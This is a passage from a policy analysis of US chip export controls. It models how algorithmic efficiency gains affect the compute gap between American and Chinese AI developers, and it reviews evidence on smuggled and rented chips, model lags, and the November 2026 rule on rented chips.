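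Pilz and colleagues then traced how a hypothetical new capability would spread among a large company, a smaller one and an individual. The large company reaches it first. Further efficiency gains bring it within the smaller company's budget and eventually the individual's, but the same gains also give the large company more advanced capabilities. The scenario assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, all developers have equal access to better methods and hardware, and nobody can use a model someone else trained.

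None of these assumptions is quite true, as they acknowledged. Large companies have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some discoveries private, which widens the gap. Paid access to models, published weights and theft narrow it. The chip controls add another inequality, because Chinese developers can use a better algorithm as soon as someone publishes it but cannot freely buy better chips.

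### A toy model of the gap

A toy model makes the effect of each assumption easier to see:

capability = a + b × log10(E × C)

C is a developer's compute and E is the efficiency of its methods. The constant a sets the zero point of the scale, and b is the capability a developer gains from ten times as much compute. The logarithm is a reasonable starting point because *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a multi-benchmark index that correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute.

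If one developer has ten times as much compute as the other and their methods are equally good, the gap in capability is b. A tenfold ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

| What happens to efficiency | The compute gap acts like | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | b |
| Both developers gain threefold | 10 | b |
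| Only the poorer developer gains threefold | 3.3 | 0.52b |
| Only the richer developer gains threefold | 30 | 1.48b |
| Both gain, and the gain grows as C^k | 10^(1 + k) | (1 + k)b |
| The poorer gains threefold a year, and the richer adopts each gain six months late | 5.8 | 0.76b |

A shared threefold gain adds b × log10(3), or 0.48b, to both developers' capability, so the difference between them stays the same. If the poorer developer keeps the method to itself, the gap falls from b to b × log10(10/3), or 0.52b. This closes only about half the gap because 3 is about halfway from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale.

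The size of k depends on the method. The scaling exponents from the MIT study imply a k of only about 0.04 for improvements to the transformer since 2017. If recent methods resemble those improvements, scale-dependence adds little to the richer developer's lead.

The speed of adoption could matter more. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a developer that is always six months late uses methods √3, or about 1.73, times less efficient than the current best. If that developer has ten times as much compute as its rival, and the rival uses the best methods, its effective lead is 10 / 1.73, or about 5.8 times. A one-year delay reduces the lead to 3.3 times, and a 2.1-year delay cancels it. This assumes that the developer with less compute finds all the new methods. If each developer finds half of them and adopts the other's six months late, their methods are equally efficient and the gap stays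 tenfold.

The model leaves out everything that doesn't change E or C. It can account for better data as a rise in E, but it doesn't account for a product's popularity or how well an army uses what it buys. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises the use of compute as shorthand for capability and cites earlier warnings that training compute is not the same as reasoning ability.

### Why the controls can both preserve a lead and only delay China

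Keep both developers' compute constant and let their shared efficiency grow threefold a year. On a graph of capability against time, they follow two parallel lines that rise by 0.48b a year. The vertical distance between the lines is always b. The horizontal distance is the time the poorer developer needs to reach the richer one's present capability, which is the time efficiency takes to grow tenfold:

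log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

People who say the controls preserve a lead are comparing the two developers on the same date, while those who say the controls only delay China are comparing the dates on which the two reach the same capability. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made both points to The Cipher Brief, saying that pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power but that reaching any given capability takes less and less. He expected China to remain a fast follower if the United States kept its advantage in computing power.

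Faster progress shortens the delay without reducing the lead. The following rates span most of the published estimates:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay from a tenfold compute gap | Extra delay if the gap doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2 months |

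The last two rates are the catch-up estimates from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fit this question better than estimates of frontier progress. Part of that catch-up may come from distillation, which American companies can restrict. At these rates, even a control that halved China's compute would delay China by only a few months.

Constant compute is an unrealistic assumption unless the controls work perfectly. Suppose instead that the poorer developer's compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the historical rate for large training runs. If efficiency also triples each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the richer developer's present level in about 11 months. In this example, a control that froze the poorer developer's compute would delay it by another 14 months.

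The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. Losing that third would make the gap 1.5 times as large, which would add about four months to the delay if the yearly gain is threefold and two months if it is tenfold. The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, not to this delay. ChinaTalk's calculation and mine both depend on strict enforcement, and my four-month figure also assumes that China does not replace the lost chips.

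### Diminishing returns

If more compute eventually stops making models much better, a developer with less of it can catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call models trained on small budgets "meek" and predict that they will approach the performance of the best. They use a scaling law for the error in predicting the next token:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

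A developer using 2e24 FLOP and one using 2e25 FLOP reach losses that differ by 0.055. If both become three times as efficient, the difference falls by about 16%, to 0.046. The compute gap remains tenfold, but both developers are closer to the minimum loss of 1.7.

In their own scenario, the compute gap grows as well. Two developers start with a budget of $1,000 each. One never increases it, while the other multiplies it by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware that improves 1.4-fold. By their formula, the difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years, when the larger developer is spending roughly 70 times as much, and then shrinks even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With the smaller exponent from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, the peak comes after about 10 years.

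A small difference in loss can still matter. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model must learn arithmetic to predict the few tokens that involve it, and that a slight advantage may decide who wins in direct competition. They are also unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that are not in human text. Their evidence from real models was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models sold at a fixed low price had moved closer to the best models. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing.

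Three members of the same MIT group returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and found that the answer depends on the measure. They call a measure P "meek" if the gap between two developers disappears even when one's effective compute grows faster forever:

P(g^t × C) − P(h^t × C) → 0 as t grows, for any growth rates g > h > 1

Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually approach that maximum. A measure without one is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). The toy model's measure grows as log C, so the gap between the developers never closes.

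Related measures of the same ability can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails the task if it gets one step wrong. With a tenfold compute gap and the scaling law above, the poorer developer's error rate per step is about 1.43 times the richer one's. Halving both error rates takes roughly 90 times as much effective compute:

| | Poorer developer | Richer developer |
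|---|---|---|
| Success on one step, before | 98.57% | 99.00% |
| Success on one step, after | 99.29% | 99.50% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, before | 48 steps | 69 steps |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, after | 97 steps | 138 steps |

The gap in success per step halves, while the gap in task length roughly doubles. An engineer who checks a coding model's work every few steps will eventually notice almost no difference between the developers' models, but the difference will become more noticeable to an engineer who wants to leave the model working alone for as long as possible.

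Fogelson and colleagues conclude from this that export controls can sustain a lasting gap when performance has no maximum that matters. If there is such a maximum, the controls only delay the rival, provided that its hardware and algorithms keep improving. They also warn that convergence may take a long time and that the gap may widen first. The long-run result may therefore be of little use to a government that cares about the next five years.

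### Capabilities that matter above a threshold

Some dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing, such as guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do it, further improvement may matter much less, so the delay is a better measure of the controls' value than the lead. The fourth premise fails for controls aimed at these dangers, and open innovation works against such controls even if closed developers benefit just as much.

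The problem grows as training takes less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which governments monitor large clusters and forbid training runs above a certain size. As efficiency improves, they have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether. US chip controls have a further weakness here because they apply mainly to China, and efficiency gains also help small groups elsewhere.

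A lead can still be useful against a fixed danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers are likely to discover a dangerous capability first and can use the time before others reach it to prepare defences. For example, a company might find and repair software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly disputes the claim that efficiency gains defeat all limits on compute, arguing that the same gains usually improve larger models, which developers with plenty of compute can use for countermeasures.

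This works only where defence is feasible. A very good model for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. In cyber conflict, however, some of the danger has no threshold, because the number of targets an attacker can reach, its speed and its ability to adapt to defenders all keep increasing with capability. A government can therefore need a lead in cyber capabilities and a delay in biological ones, and a shared efficiency gain affects those two aims differently.

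### Chips for running models

The toy model treats all compute as training compute, but developers also need chips to run their models. Suppose two countries have equally good models, and one can run 1 million tasks a day while the other can run 10 million. A shared threefold gain in inference efficiency raises these numbers to 3 million and 30 million. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 9 million tasks to 27 million. Where quantity counts, as in customer service or searching software for flaws, the country with more chips would therefore get more economic or military benefit from an equally good model.

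More inference compute can also improve the answer to a single question, though this benefit has a limit. A model can try a problem many times if software can recognise a correct answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a formula that often fits the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

log(chance of success) = a × k^b, with a and b both negative

With a = −1 and b = −0.5, chosen for illustration, a developer that makes one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, and a developer with more compute that makes ten attempts succeeds 73% of the time. If a shared efficiency gain lets both make 100 times as many attempts, their chances rise to 90% and 97%. The advantage of the developer with more compute falls from 36 percentage points to about 6.

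The cost of running a model of a given quality also falls quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* estimates that the effective size of the model a user can run on a fixed budget grows 9-fold a year, based on the slowest of several estimated rates of price decline. At that rate, a user with a tenth of another's budget per token could run an equally good model about a year later. Competition between companies may account for part of the fall in prices, so the technical gain could be smaller. The user also needs access to a good model, which for a Chinese company may mean an open-weight one.

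### Research done by AI systems

So far, efficiency gains have not depended on who has the chips. This will change if AI systems do much of the research, because a company with more chips can run more of these systems. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that the benefits to frontier companies were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected these benefits to become much larger within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

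Suppose that AI-assisted research improves the richer developer's methods fourfold a year and the poorer one's threefold, and that neither shares them. After two years, the tenfold compute gap would have the same effect as a gap of about 18-fold. If the poorer developer published its methods, the gap would widen further, since the richer one would add them to its own. The poorer developer would still reach the richer one's starting level after 2.1 years, because its own efficiency would triple each year, as before.

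How quickly this advantage would grow depends on how well automated researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Forethought is more optimistic about that than Josephson. Either way, the developer with more chips can run more automated researchers and larger experiments.

According to Epoch AI, AI systems can improve themselves at an accelerating rate if each increase in research effort produces a proportionally larger increase in software efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold and are very uncertain. Above the threshold, even a short lead could grow rapidly, and a control that delayed a rival by a few months would matter much more than the toy model implies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats this kind of self-improvement as central to the debate over US technology controls.

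The benefit to the lead still depends on secrecy. If the improved methods leak or are published in papers, the developer with less compute can use them too. If a company sells access to its best research model, competitors can also use that model.

### Does efficiency make chips more valuable?

After DeepSeek released R1, two think tanks argued that its success strengthened the case for controls. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even more powerful models, unless they had already made the same discoveries privately. Its co-author Lennart Heim also helped write the 2023 paper on the access and performance effects, so the RAND argument applies the same model and is not independent support for it.

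RAND also considered two uses of compute that the simple model omits: running experiments, most of which fail, and running models to generate training data for their successors. With more compute, American companies could find and test more methods than their competitors. Given Barnett's estimates, this advantage probably matters more for testing methods at full scale than for inventing them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued that efficiency gains go into the next generation of large models. It compared compute to oil, saying that large oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel.

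The comparison works better for running models than for training them. A threefold gain in inference lets every chip do three times as much work, so each chip is worth more unless the price of that work falls by two-thirds or more. In training, the toy model gives a different answer. The capability that a developer gains from a little more compute is

b / (C × ln 10)

for each additional unit, and E does not appear in the formula. A more efficient developer gains no more capability from its next thousand chips than a less efficient one with the same number. If loss is the measure, it gains less. For efficiency to make training chips more valuable, the additional capability has to be worth more at higher levels, as it might be if a slightly better model could take over an entire job.

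Epoch AI predicted in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* that better algorithms would increase spending on compute, including as a share of GDP. Higher spending would widen the compute gap if American companies could buy more chips and Chinese ones could not. The controls and investors' money would cause that widening, with efficiency providing only the incentive to spend.

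The Foundation for American Innovation also accepted the access effect. It expected models at the 2024 frontier to spread "by default" and thought that trying to prevent this through licensing would probably fail. It said the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model had already fallen tenfold less than two years after GPT-4's release. This is close to the 2.1 years in the toy model, though the fall in cost includes cheaper hardware. The foundation recommended active defence against capabilities that were already dangerous in 2024, so its case for the controls rests on what larger models will later be able to do.

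Critics reply that the controls themselves caused the efficiency gains. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to innovate, while their American counterparts, with plenty of chips, had less reason to. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* repeated the argument in November 2026. RAND answered that American companies also work to improve efficiency and that, if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. RAND's argument shows that scarcity is not an advantage overall, but scarcity could still direct more effort towards saving compute. Start-ups also lack money, data and staff.

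Suppose, in the toy model, that without controls the compute gap would be fivefold and efficiency would grow threefold a year. The poorer developer would then reach the richer one's present level in about 18 months. If the controls double the gap to tenfold, they shorten that delay only if scarcity raises the yearly efficiency gain above about 4.8-fold. A smaller increase, to fourfold, would lengthen the delay to 20 months. If everyone shares the new methods, the richer developer's lead grows from 0.7b to b however fast efficiency improves. The controls could therefore shorten China's delay and still increase the American lead.

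Brookings also warned that China would eventually make its own advanced chips and combine them with its efficient methods. In the toy model, Chinese chips would narrow the lead by reducing the compute gap. Methods that American companies also use would not change the lead further, but they would raise the capability that China could reach with those chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the controls buy time, and that their value depends on what the United States and its allies do with it.

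## What the record of chip controls shows

Four years of export controls offer some evidence on whether better methods can replace chips or developers need both. If methods can replace chips, Chinese laboratories should have caught up with American ones on much less compute, and losing some of that compute should barely have slowed them. Otherwise, they should have stayed behind and slowed down when their supply shrank. The evidence is imperfect because restricted chips reached China throughout, and nobody outside the country knows exactly how much compute it has.

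### Spending and chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, while Alibaba aimed to spend more than $50 billion over three years, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q1 revenue miss heightens pressure for AI payoff*. That averages about $175 billion a year for each American company, roughly ten times Alibaba's $17 billion. Tencent has been raising its budget quickly, with capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in the whole first half, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Its nine-month total of about $23 billion was still less than a fifth of what the four American companies planned, on average, for the same length of time.

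Capital spending is only a rough guide to compute. It includes buildings and equipment for other businesses, and it leaves out rented chips, which matter more to Chinese companies because they cannot freely buy the best ones.

Estimates of the number of chips avoid that problem but have wide margins of error. They are expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million, counting chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled, made in China or can use remotely.

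Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. On that estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, or 9% of a world total of 22 million.

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much one laboratory can use. Epoch AI points out that China's compute is spread over many developers and tends to have a high defect rate, both of which make large training runs harder.

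### Rented and smuggled chips

Much of China's compute comes from sources that the controls did not cover or failed to stop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, Hindustan Times reported.

Epoch AI's figure of a third for smuggled chips leaves out remote access, which the estimate of a fifth includes. If a quarter of China's compute is abroad, a fifth of the total equals about 27% of the compute inside the country, which is fairly close to Epoch AI's figure.

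Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are uncertain because successful smuggling is secret. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started from alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In one of these cases, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate has a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's compute.

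Smuggling was previously a smaller source of China's compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that it accounted for 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Estimates of remote access vary too. King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of China's total, well above the Institute for Progress figure.

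The record up to November 2026 therefore covers only leaky controls, and Chinese laboratories' success in that period does not show how they would have done under controls that worked. Without the rented and smuggled chips, China would have had a little over half as much compute, and its compute gap with the United States would have been about 1.8 times as large. In the toy model used earlier, that adds six or seven months to China's delay if efficiency triples each year, and three months if it grows tenfold a year.

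### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The open-weight group can include American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it excludes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. The two averages also cover different periods, so the lower figure for open models does not show that Chinese models have started improving faster.

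Even a single index can give different lags. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, twice the four-month lag. One reason, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is that developers release models at irregular intervals. If American models scored 148 in October and 153 in January, and a Chinese model scores 150 in June, its lag is eight months counting from the American model it has beaten, or five counting from the one it has not yet matched. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' results, which scaling01 prefers, makes the estimate depend less on individual releases.

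The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, to be about eight months behind the frontier. It estimates a capability level θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI converts θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4-Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

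DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, V4-Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train on a test they have never seen, so PortBench is probably the better guide to general ability. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek decided which results to publish. But CAISI also has a stake in the findings, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

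CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

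| Evaluator | Models compared with the frontier | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Many tests | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | Many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
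| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

The narrower range for cyber depends on the model examined. On the main simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability even when it came out.

Closed models had also just improved. UK AISI describes the gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 exploit-writing tests, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

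Other measures can understate or overstate the gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Defence24 cited the index as evidence that the controls had failed. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, especially on tests where every good model does well. Rankings can overstate the gap. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because several American companies had released better models.

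Executives' impressions of the gap are inconclusive. In April 2026, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap may be widening. Two months later, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long.

An average lag of seven months is short for a developer with a tenth of the compute. In the toy model, such a developer stays seven months behind only if its effective compute grows about 52-fold a year. If its actual compute grows fourfold a year, better methods, better data and distillation together have to provide another factor of 13. That is close to the published estimates of catch-up progress and far above the usual estimate of threefold progress in pre-training. If the compute gap is fivefold rather than tenfold, the required factor drops to four. Nobody knows the compute behind individual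 models well enough to choose between these figures, so nobody can infer from the lag how much of China's progress came from efficiency.

### Whether scarcity produced the methods

The claim that the controls caused China's efficiency innovations goes further than the claim that China coped with the controls. Brookings called the new training methods a "direct result" of the controls. Defence24 made the same argument about R1.

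DeepSeek's main methods date from 2024, after the first controls of October 2022. That timing is consistent with the claim, but DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, so it has no work from before the controls to compare with its later work. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory came too late to have influenced V3, which DeepSeek released that month.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and the H800's main weakness was its slow links. A method that saves communication between chips therefore fits the claim better than one that saves something else:

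| DeepSeek's method | What it mainly saves | Connection with the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping communication with computation | Time lost to slow links | Direct |
| Sending each token to at most four machines | Traffic over slow links | Direct |
| 8-bit training | Computing time, memory and traffic | Partial |
| Latent attention | Memory when the model runs | Weak |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Weak, because it adds traffic |
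| Group relative policy optimisation | Memory in post-training | Weak |

The export controls fairly clearly led to the first two methods, which DeepSeek designed to work around links that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the rule. The mixture of experts, which accounts for most of V3's advantage over Meta's Llama 3.1, is harder to attribute to the controls because it moves a great deal of data between chips, which the H800 does badly. DeepSeek might still have chosen it because it had too few chips of any kind.

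Companies with plenty of chips also developed ways to save compute. Google introduced multi-query attention and applied mixture of experts to language models years before the controls. Large companies have a financial reason to do this work, since a small percentage saving on a huge bill is a lot of money. Muon began with a small group trying to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, a goal unrelated to export rules. Scarcity is evidently not necessary for this kind of innovation, though it may have led Chinese laboratories to put more effort into it.

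The Chinese focus on efficiency also has causes other than American policy. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, Chan linked it to the export controls, weak domestic chips and far less access to capital. A start-up with little money has to be careful with compute even if it can legally buy any chip it wants.

An econometric study could help to separate these causes, for example by testing whether research at Chinese laboratories turned towards efficiency more sharply after October 2022 than research at equally well-funded laboratories elsewhere. Neither Brookings nor Defence24 cites such a study. Defence24 points to the growth of China's semiconductor funds, but the first dates from 2014, and money for chip factories is not evidence about training methods. The claim is plausible for DeepSeek's communication software but untested for most of the rest.

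### What more chips would have changed

Leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. These statements might be partly an excuse, but Chinese companies' behavior supports them. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Companies probably wouldn't pay that much, or rent chips in Malaysia, if better software could substitute for the chips.

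More chips would first have helped Chinese developers run their models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the model was slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Mint also cited a report that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid the same problem.

Mint argues that the shortage helps explain why Chinese companies give their models away. If Moonshot lacks the chips to serve its customers, an American hosting company can serve them instead. The controls may therefore have increased the supply of open-weight models that other developers can study. But a company can give away weights without publishing its training methods, so the shortage explains only part of the openness.

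With more chips, DeepSeek could also have trained a larger model by the same methods or tested more ideas at full scale. Latent attention and mixture of experts still work when chips are plentiful. DeepSeek might have looked less hard for further ways to save compute, as Brookings would expect, but it would have ended up with a worse model only if it had become much less inventive.

Tencent's experience suggests that it takes more than chips to build a leading model. In August 2025, the company said it had enough chips to train its models, according to CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate*. Nine months later, its own model still trailed those of Moonshot and DeepSeek in coding, and Tencent used DeepSeek's models in its main chatbot.

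### The rule of November 2026

The licensing rule for rented chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, comes closer to an experiment because it reduces one source of compute while leaving every published method available. If efficiency can replace chips, Chinese laboratories should adjust quickly, but most of the evidence so far consists of forecasts.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An unnamed source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation for the delay, and said the new rule could push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. BIS announced the rule in the middle of November, so it can hardly explain why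 a model planned for that month was unfinished, though it could explain a further delay.

Moonshot depends more on foreign compute because it rents chips to train its models and prefers overseas providers. Another unnamed source told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. The source said Chinese capacity could not make up the difference. On its usual schedule, Moonshot's next major release would come around January 2027, but the source expected Kimi K4 around the middle of that year. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, looked for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

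Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule would probably slow the company's next model. Chief strategy officer James Mitchell said it would do little harm to the cloud business, which mainly runs models, and that Tencent's more efficient models could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Mitchell had a reason to reassure investors, but a company would not normally volunteer, as Lau did, that its next model will probably be late. ServerNews' *Tencent* adds that Oracle withdrew from a deal to rent the company 100,000 chips.

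Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

Stockpiles will reduce the effect on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are believed to hold many Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories have fewer chips in reserve, and unlike the conglomerates they need new models to attract investors. Beijing has also contributed to the shortage by in effect blocking imports of the H200, which Washington allows, to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage became serious.

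### Domestic chips

The long-term effect of the rule depends largely on Huawei and its suppliers. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in 2026, David Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

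The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggest that the disadvantage varies with the task:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, thousand TFLOP/s | 2 | 35 to 50 | 18 to 25 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 288 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 19.2 to 22 | about 5 |
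| Link speed, terabytes per second | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Pre-training mostly needs arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is largest. Inference, or generating text, often depends more on memory, where the lead is smaller. This supports Mitchell's view that domestic chips are good enough for inference. The figures are theoretical peaks, and the arithmetic figures may not measure exactly the same kind of calculation.

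A chip also has to keep working through a months-long training run. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The run failed even though the company had been among the world's best at using limited hardware efficiently. The problem may be temporary, since DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, The Straits Times wrote in November 2026. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that 2027 would be a "critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs.

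Production is another limit. The foundry SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is short of advanced tools. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies have sold since 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. UBS, a bank, nevertheless expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A higher domestic share would not necessarily mean that China had more compute in total, because the share also rises when Nvidia sells less there.

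### Why the test is confounded

The rule came while American companies were making distillation harder, so a slowdown at the end of 2026 might reflect a loss of chips, training data, or both. Reuters' source at Moonshot said the company had already begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

As Chan expects, the defences against distillation should mainly affect post-training, while the limits on rented chips should mainly affect pre-training. In DeepSeek's past training runs, post-training took much less compute than pre-training. A data centre with 750 chips, about the size the rule allows without a licence, could have repeated the post-training of R1-Zero and R1 in about eight days if its chips were as fast as H800s. Pre-training V3 there would have taken 148 days, and flagship models have grown since. Recent post-training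 uses more compute than R1's did, so the difference between the two stages has probably become smaller.

The effect on pre-training should also appear later, because pre-training happens earlier in a model's development. Models released in late 2026 used chips that their developers had rented or bought months before. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS says it will consider their requests case by case. If a laboratory loses its chips in February, its models might not be visibly late or weak until the middle of 2027.

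For the same reason, the rule cannot have caused the late November rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies had just released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in a way that lowered the Chinese models' relative position.

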